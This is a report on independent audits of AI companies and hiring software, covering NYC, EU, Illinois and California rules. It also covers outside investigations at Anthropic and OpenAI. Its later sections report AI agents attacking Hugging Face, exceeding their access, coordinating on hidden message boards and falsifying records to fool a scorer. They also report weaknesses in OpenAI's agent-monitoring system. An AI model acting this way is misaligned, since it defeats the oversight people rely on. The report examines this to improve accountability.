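### What independence costs

These cases suggest several ways to protect an audit, all of which have drawbacks.

| Arrangement | What it helps to prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A company choosing a lenient auditor | The auditor may not know the company's technology |
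| Pooled fees | A company using payment to influence findings | Somebody has to run the fund and keep it independent |
| Unannounced visits | A company preparing for the day | The staff who can explain a record may be away |
| Repeat checks | Invented or careless results | Some of the work has to be done twice |
| Rotation | An auditor becoming too close to a client | Each new auditor has to learn the systems again |
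| Cooling-off periods | An auditor going easy on a past or future employer | Fewer experts are available |

Rotation alone did little in Gujarat, where the three-year limit applied under the old system. When an auditor reached the limit, the factory chose and paid the next one. A rotation rule is more likely to help if someone other than the company picks the replacement.

Frequent rotation also wastes specialist knowledge. If an auditor needs three months to understand a company's systems and changes clients every year, she spends a quarter of her time learning, compared with a twentieth if she changes every five years. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors have a lot to learn, as they do in finance. A regulator could also replace one member of a team at a time, so the others can pass on what they know.

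A regulator that assigns auditors at random can first list those qualified for a particular system, then draw from that list. If only two firms qualify, random assignment achieves little, because the audited company can try to stay on good terms with both. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations lacking some of the necessary expertise could work in groups or hire subcontractors, which would lengthen the list.

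They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. An auditor who has just left a company may know its weaknesses well, but she may also have friends there and, as Koivula and Tlaie point out, shares she cannot yet sell. Where experts are scarce, a regulator could let her explain the company's systems to the audit team without taking part in its conclusions.

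Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which AI companies would contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. This would keep any one company from buying a favourable report. But if contributions are voluntary, a large company could threaten to leave after a harsh report, so the fund would be safer with a legal duty to contribute or several years' money in reserve.

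### How far the results apply to AI

The Gujarat results apply most directly to organisations that make many similar decisions, such as benefits agencies and insurers. A second reviewer can recheck a random sample of the first auditor's cases against payslips or medical charts, as the colleges did when they repeated the pollution readings.

An audit of a company's most advanced AI models is harder to repeat than the pollution audits in Gujarat, where the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. Two competent assessors, both honest and careful, can disagree about whether an AI model is safe because they chose different tests. A bonus for matching the second assessor could then encourage both to run only the most predictable tests. Repeat checks and accuracy bonuses would work better for narrower claims, such as whether a safeguard blocks a fixed set of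 dangerous requests.

Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms, so an auditor could lose one client and stay in business. There are far fewer leading AI companies, and an assessor who offends one may lose much of her possible work. Having so few companies makes independent payment more valuable for AI but random assignment harder to arrange. Gujarat's regulator could also shut a factory down. Without a comparable threat, an accurate audit might not change what an AI company does.

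The experiments in Ghana are less direct evidence, because party workers moving voters between villages have little in common with engineers testing software. But the experiments still give a reason to look beyond the system a company offers for inspection. An AI company could apply strict safeguards to the product under audit while using a less restricted model internally. Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing the whole organisation, including its internal use of AI.

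Unannounced testing is in some ways easier with AI than with factories, because an assessor can use a product through an ordinary customer account without anyone having to admit her to a site. The company should not know that the account is hers, since it could treat her requests differently. She should also compare her results with records of how the product behaves for real customers, as the West Virginia researchers compared laboratory results with results on the road. If only the company's own staff can use a model, she would need the company to give her access.

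## What audit laws require and what audits under them have shown

Companies can refuse to let outside assessors test their internal models, so some laws require them to hire an independent auditor and publish at least part of the findings. One such law, New York City's Local Law 144, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, and it has been in force long enough to produce results. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, CIO Dive reported.

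### New York City's hiring audits

According to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, an employer that uses a covered tool to fill a job in the city must have it audited every year, publish the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. But the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override a human's conclusion. An employer that shows recruiters a score next to a CV can decide that the law does not apply, and outsiders can't see how much weight the score has.

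To count as independent, the auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. The employer or the vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

The auditor's main task is to calculate *impact ratios*. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software passes 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 30% / 50% = 0.6. For tools that give a score, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has met its duty to publish and can keep using the tool, unless another discrimination law prohibits it.

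The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. The ratios don't show whether the people the software rejected were qualified. An audit can also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide large differences.

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 (women) |
| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 (men) |
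| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

Both employers could publish the combined ratio of 1.0, although each has a ratio of 0.6 in its own hiring.

The auditor also depends on the employer's records. Suppose an earlier filter rejected another 100 women before the software scored anyone, and the employer's data leaves them out. Then only 30 of 200 women, or 15 per cent, got through, and the true ratio for the whole process is 0.3. An auditor who reports 0.6 has calculated correctly from flawed records, as did the caseworker who added up the duplicate wages.

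*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect. An audit may exclude some periods of past data if it discloses the choice. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the reliability of the data among the law's problems. They work for an auditing firm that sells software for these audits, so they have an interest in how cities write such laws, but they also know the data firsthand.

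### Few audits, and mostly flattering ones

Early evidence on compliance came from student investigators who searched employers' websites for audits and notices. *Null Compliance* (2024) found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports that 14 of 267 employers had posted an audit and 12 a notice. In both counts, only about one employer in 20 had posted an audit.

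The other 19 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer had one of these reasons or is ignoring the law.

Most of the audits the researchers found had ratios above the 0.8 guideline. According to Consumer Reports, this is weak evidence that hiring software is fair, because other research suggested that many tools fall below the guideline, so employers were probably posting good results and withholding bad ones. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, while the city's fine for not publishing starts at no more than $500. The researchers suggested that lawyers might advise a company to risk the fine rather than the lawsuit. Each day counts as a new violation, so fines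 can add up, but only if somebody notices that the company hasn't published its audit.

Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later collected every audit they could find as of November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest US companies had audits in the collection. Nearly all of the 500 use some kind of hiring software, though the law doesn't cover all of it.

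### The comptroller repeats the city's checks

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of that enforcement. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies that the department had reviewed. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints.

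The 17 instances do not give a citywide rate, because they were only potential violations and one company can account for several. Comparing them with the department's single finding is still informative because both concern the same companies. As in Gujarat, a second examiner repeated the first one's work and got a very different answer.

The comptroller's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants often did not know that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. Since a better review of websites won't solve this, the department would need to ask employers what software they use and compare the answers with an outside record, such as a vendor's list of its customers in the city.

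The city has since promised improvements, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. City & State (2026), covering a later audit by the comptroller, noted that the city relies on its own agencies to report what AI they use. A spokesman for the city's technology office replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. That number could grow because agencies report more thoroughly or because they use more AI, and it does not show how many tools they left out.

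### Yearly audits of the largest platforms in Europe

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether they meet their duties under the DSA, such as handling complaints properly and assessing the risks their services create.

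Platforms must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises. An audit firm cannot accept a fee that depends on the result, audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or have sold it related services in the previous 12 months, but the platform still chooses the firm.

The auditor's overall opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. If it is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't. It must publish the audit report and this response within three months of receiving the report. It may remove confidential material from the public version, but the Commission and the national regulator get the full version. A platform that breaches the DSA can be fined up to 6 per cent of its yearly worldwide turnover.

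Platforms published the first reports in late 2024 and a second round a year later. The overall opinions reveal little, because failing one duty is enough for a negative opinion. If a platform had a 95 per cent chance of passing on each of 50 duties, and the results were independent, it would pass on all of them about 8 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁰). A negative opinion could mean one late form or a serious failure to protect children. To tell which, readers have to look at the conclusion for each duty and the tests behind it.

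The auditor's tests start from the platform's material. Under the Commission's audit rules, the platform describes to the auditor its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can reject a weak benchmark or run her own tests, so the review is not necessarily limited to what the platform provides. But a sample from the platform's complaint database cannot include complaints that never reached the database. To check for those, she would also have to submit a few complaints herself or get copies from users.

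In July 2024, before the first yearly audit was due, the Commission published preliminary findings on all three breaches for which it later fined X, so the case did not originate in an audit. Researchers whom X refused also had letters that the company did not control. An auditor checking how X treated applicants would do well to ask them for those letters and compare the letters with X's files.

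### Illinois: audits of the companies that build the largest AI models

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the developers of the most advanced AI models. The bill had passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits only of *large frontier developers*, companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, these companies must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people,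 or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The plan must also cover models that the company uses only internally.

The audit duty starts on the same date or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, but the Act's text refers only to the section on frameworks, transparency reports and honest public statements. The duty to report serious incidents to the state is in another section, though the auditor could still look at how the company responds to incidents, because the company's framework has to cover that.

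The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The Act does not require auditor rotation or a cooling-off period for staff who move between the two.

The auditor is entitled to all materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes. The company may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict her from taking notes or keeping copies. This makes leaks less likely, which matters when a document describes how to steal a model. But if someone later challenges her conclusion, the only records supporting it may be ones the company holds.

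The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and the Act allows the company to redact the report even if they ask for access to it. The attorney general could seek the redacted material in a lawsuit, and the company must keep the full report until five years after it stops deploying the model.

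A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue. Only the attorney general can bring a case to seek these penalties.

The Act's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face break-in caused neither. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that the Act did not require it to report the break-in.

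### California's auditors, New York's missing audit and the European code

California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, and neither requires AI developers to be audited. SB 813 directs a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating *independent verification organisations*, groups with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

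According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may take payment from the companies they assess, at market rates and regardless of the result. They must report to the state each year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found at each company. Companies' incentive to be audited is mainly legal. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case. A company that expects lawsuits might pay for an audit and would have good reason to want a favourable result.

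From January 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to check the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors cannot audit their own work, and no individual may examine a subject for which they had major responsibility at the company in the past 12 months. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. Accountants who follow their profession's own standards are exempt from most of these rules.

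The registered auditor gives her report to the company, and California's AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. She must keep the evidence for her results for at least ten years. That could be difficult if one audit served both California and Illinois, because Illinois lets a company stop her from taking copies.

A new California law, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits and send summaries to the attorney general, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026).

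New York's RAISE Act covers mostly the same developers as the Illinois law but does not require audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. It requires companies to publish a framework and report serious incidents. The state can punish false statements, but it has to discover them without an auditor's help.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have outside evaluators test their most capable models, with enough access to test them properly. These evaluators examine what a model can do, whereas an Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its plan. A company can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while experts are scarce, but it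 relies on the company to conduct the search. Signing is voluntary, but the EU AI Act requires companies to assess these models whether or not they sign.

| | Whom it covers | What outsiders examine | What the public sees | Possible penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Whether the company follows its framework and the rules around it | A summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2028 |
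| California SB 813 | Assessors who apply for designation | The risks of an AI system, if its developer asks | The criteria for assessors | Loss of designation | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Internal controls | The auditor's entry in the register | Removal from the register | January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No audit required | The company's own framework and reports | Same as Illinois | January 2027 |
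| EU code of practice | Companies that sign | The most capable models | Summaries, where needed to limit risk | Fines under the AI Act, up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | Fines possible since August 2026 |

### The White House accord and the fight over state laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on what the administration calls "Super Intelligence". CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that the companies committed to regulate themselves, set up internal teams that monitor what their models can do, use independent external auditors, and have a board committee oversee the internal and external reports.

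The accord is voluntary and nonbinding. A company that dropped its auditor would break a public promise and could be embarrassed, but the government could not fine it for that. It makes sense for auditors to report to the board because directors can overrule the managers whose work is under review. But directors can also withhold a bad report unless a law makes them publish it.

Congress had not passed a comprehensive law on AI by November 2026. A draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, public since June, would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws that "specifically regulate the development" of AI models, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026). Illinois might then be unable to enforce its audit requirement, depending on how courts read those words. Supporters of a single federal standard argue that conflicting state rules are costly,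 especially for start-ups, but this argument has little force against the Illinois requirement, which applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

The Illinois law already lets a developer comply by following a federal standard instead, provided the state has designated that standard and it requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's own.

Colorado's first AI law would have required companies to conduct yearly impact assessments of systems that make consequential decisions. In May 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect, the state replaced it with one that doesn't require the assessments (Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026)). The new law instead lets people ask for corrections to inaccurate personal data and a human review after an adverse decision. For someone with a duplicate wage on her file, the right to correct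 it is more useful than a yearly assessment of the whole system. But a federal court order temporarily prevents the state's attorney general from enforcing the new law (The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026)).

### Do audits only certify paperwork?

Critics often say that audit laws test whether a company has the right documents. This criticism partly applies to the Illinois law because the developer writes the framework that the auditor uses to judge it. The Act lists ten topics that a framework must address but does not set an acceptable level of risk. A company could promise little, keep that promise and get a clean report, while a competitor that missed a more demanding target would get a worse one.

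Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) is more favourable, arguing that the law moves from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work. The law's text partly supports this, since a developer has to follow its framework as well as publish it, and the auditor has to assess the controls behind it.

What an audit finds depends on how the auditor tests a framework's promises. For example, a framework might promise that staff will stop any test in which an agent escapes its limits. An auditor who reads the policy and interviews the manager responsible will find nothing wrong, but one who checks how staff responded to 50 alerts drawn at random from the monitoring system might find a case like OpenAI's alert of 27 June, after which staff let the test continue.

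The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and describe their methods, so readers will at least be able to tell whether an auditor reviewed policies or tested cases. Illinois could improve on this by adopting the rule in California's AB 1405 that auditors must list any material gaps in their evidence or access.

Defenders of audit laws reply that even a modest audit creates records that regulators can use later. New York City's experience gives this argument some support. Without the duty to publish, Gerchick and colleagues would have had no collection of reports to study, and the comptroller would have had much less to check. Publication also puts an employer's claimed ratio on record as of a particular date, so a regulator can later compare it with the original hiring data.

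A record is useful only if the regulator can get it and has staff who examine it. The city's department could read the same websites as the comptroller's staff but missed most of what the comptroller's staff found. Illinois law exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from freedom of information requests, so journalists and researchers could not examine them if the regulator failed to.

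Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" (MLex, 2026). That may be true for new laws, but the first Illinois audits will not begin until 2028. Until then, no one can compare an auditor's account of a developer with incidents that outsiders discovered on their own.

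## Outside investigators and assessors inside AI companies

The first audits under the Illinois law are more than a year away, but some AI companies have already let outsiders examine internal models and records on negotiated terms. The outsider most often involved is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do without human help and how well their developers control them.

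The terms of an outside examination largely determine what it can find. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose classifying each aspect of access separately, since an evaluator can have plenty of one and hardly any of another. Someone who can inspect every calculation inside a model but has only two days may miss a problem that an ordinary customer would notice in two months. How far readers can trust the published results also depends on which staff the evaluators could question, who paid the evaluators and who decided what they could publish.

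### Four companies, each free to leave in silence

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and explained how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one at the time, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

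METR assessed whole companies rather than individual products before they went on sale, so it could examine models that only staff were using. Each company received a private report and decided which of its non-public facts METR could use. METR then wrote the public report itself. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluations for approval.

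A company could still leave the exercise without an announcement at any point before it approved its material. If six companies had started and the two with the weakest monitoring had left, the report would have made the industry look safer than it was, and readers could not have known. METR also mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

METR explained that its work depends on good relations with the companies. This was why it offered the silent exit, and it also affected which redactions it contested. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Outsiders could not see the evidence, so they could not judge whether these claims were weak enough that any careful auditor would have dropped them.

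### What Anthropic removed from METR's autumn report

From August to October, METR carried out a second exercise, this time at Anthropic alone, to examine how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its work on the next models. METR investigated for 11 weeks and published the results on 5 November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, quotes METR's summary of its access to Anthropic. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing use, staff surveys and internal documents, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information as too sensitive, and the interviews avoided particularly sensitive topics. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March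 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic could remove anything from the public version, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state only what access it had received, that material was missing, and whether its conclusions depended on that material, which they did.

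Readers can still follow the argument from the test scores, which rose an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. They can't properly check METR's statement that it saw no significant bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, because Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks. The omission matters because METR's view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and someone with the full report could judge whether more data might have changed it again.

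Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to develop AI faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. The concern about helping others would hold even for a company with no interest in profit, but readers have to trust Anthropic that it applies to each deleted passage. Anthropic could let another outside expert read the full report and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Mowshowitz would prefer that Congress subpoena the company.

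### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate a single event, its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, were two METR employees and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026.

| | Terms of the investigation |
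|---|---|
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July |
| Data | About 1,300 transcripts, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board |
| Staff | Detailed conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Payment | No fee, but free computing credits, of which the team used about $400,000 |
| Publication | The investigators' own conclusions, from which OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

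OpenAI set the dates and added the question of whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It said it chose 26 June because that was the day a model first gained administrator access to the software store where the agents later kept their message board. The investigators' remit did not include checking whether this was the first time.

The dates excluded both the message boards that agents had set up during training since May and the agents' break-ins to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

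The data improved because the investigators pointed out gaps. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen this way is useful for reconstructing an attack, but not for estimating what share of the agents took part, because it will include few agents that didn't. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

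To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for each one in the agents' transcripts. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so this cross-check could not reveal an agent that was missing from both.

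The investigators could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI gave them more data several times when they asked.

OpenAI limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. The private report had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. The investigators state at the top of the published report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

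### Falsified records and an implicated analyst

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, the agents had falsified parts of the record of what they had done. As far as the investigators could tell from the agents' reasoning, the agents were trying to mislead the test's automatic scorer and were not thinking of human readers. Every case the team found was a small and obvious trial.

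A transcript is normally the best evidence of what an agent did, but here the agents under investigation had been able to alter the evidence. The 7 per cent is a minimum, because the automated search missed at least one case that the team knew about, and more skilful falsification would be harder to spot. Wijk and colleagues replied that if agents had progressed from small trials to large-scale falsification, some intermediate cases would probably have turned up. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker if the search also tends to miss intermediate cases.

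The message board raised a similar doubt, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed or deleted messages but could not rule it out. They could not use Hugging Face's logs to check, because those logs cover only Hugging Face's own servers.

The investigators also had more material than they could read in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that AI models process. If the average was two million, 1,300 transcripts contained about 2 billion words, which would take one person about 65 years to read at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked what they could by hand.

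GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5 per cent of the agents involved. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and given it a harmless description. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team had a second AI analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

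This is an unusual kind of shared error, because a model that rates an action as mostly acceptable may rate a record of it the same way. The team noticed no deliberate lies by the analysts but was not confident it would have caught any. The analysts also made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart.

It would have been useful to have a model from another developer review the transcripts too. OpenAI would hardly want to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run a freely downloadable model on its own computers. The investigators would still have needed to check that model's work, but it would have been less likely to miss the same things as GPT-5.6 Sol.

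These problems have less effect on the count of messages on the board, which is fairly reliable because a simple program can count most of them. The explanation of why agents joined the attack is less reliable because it depends more on passages that GPT-5.6 Sol selected and summarised.

### Criticism of the terms, and the investigators' defence

Critics of these arrangements point out that the company chooses its evaluator. A reader commented below METR's spring report, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." If the company dislikes a report, it can invite a different evaluator next time, or none.

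Wijk and colleagues acknowledged this pressure, writing that they knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this had affected decisions about drafting and redaction. They nevertheless stood by their claims. In support, they said that OpenAI had let them in while its own investigation was under way, answered their questions openly and provided more data than first planned.

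The report describes about 700 agents attacking another company, many of them looking for ways to tamper with records. Because this is unflattering to OpenAI, it counts against the suspicion that the terms made the investigators hide the main facts. But a reader can't tell whether the terms softened some of the wording.

Money seems to be a smaller source of pressure. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, although AI companies provide access and computing credits. In August, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had received funding commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. The credits it used at OpenAI were worth less than 0.6 per cent of that, so METR could probably have paid for them itself.

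OpenAI also provided things METR could not have bought. Over the three visits, it increased tenfold the amount of text the team could process per minute, and it let the team use GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that had been blocking analysis of the hacking material. In Gujarat, auditors who displeased a factory risked losing its future fees. An AI evaluator that refuses fees can still lose future access if it displeases the company. Paying assessors from a common fund would not remove that risk unless companies also had to give them access.

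OpenAI set stricter terms for another exercise that overlapped with the investigation. From 21 July to 11 August, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and that their devices never left the premises. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored.

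OpenAI received a 61-page report from this exercise, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers had no independent right to reveal that it had done so. OpenAI told them it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected safeguards in use, but they had not verified this. Security may justify delaying publication of the details, but it is a poor reason to hide that something was redacted, because disclosing a redaction doesn't reveal what was removed.

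Companies also have reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems. METR believed they had not obtained sensitive information. Such attacks are a reason to keep the most sensitive files on company premises, as the Illinois law allows.

### The September pledges and OpenAI's dismissals

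The investigations until then had been temporary. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies host *embedded assessors*, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access to its non-public systems and records. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that OpenAI would do so. He promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

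Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on AI safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It had not yet announced any such assessors. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. He said that he got no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. In the same post, reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

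KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports a similar account from Balesni, who said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers wrote in a joint letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

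OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach went beyond what the letter described and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It declined to give details because it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

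The accounts partly overlap. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the Wall Street Journal's sources also said the case concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation. The accounts differ on whether the employees broke the rules and whether that was the real reason for their dismissal.

OpenAI holds the file of its internal investigation, so the public can't settle either point. METR should also have its side of any correspondence with Korbak. If the dispute reached a court, a judge could compare METR's copies with OpenAI's to establish what he sent. The copies would not show what he said in person, what OpenAI's policies allowed or why its managers acted.

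The dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to assessors, even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three. An employee who doesn't know what they did wrong can't tell how to avoid it, and may decide it is safest to say nothing. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing the individuals by publishing a rule on what staff may tell an assessor and whom to ask when they are unsure.

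Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside assessors, and in November it chose four organisations, including METR.

### What Anthropic has put in place

Before either company settled its terms, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what assessors could publish. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let assessors publish promptly and disclose the limits on access and redactions. The next day Anthropic announced an arrangement that meets much of this proposal.

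According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can challenge them in public without revealing what was redacted.

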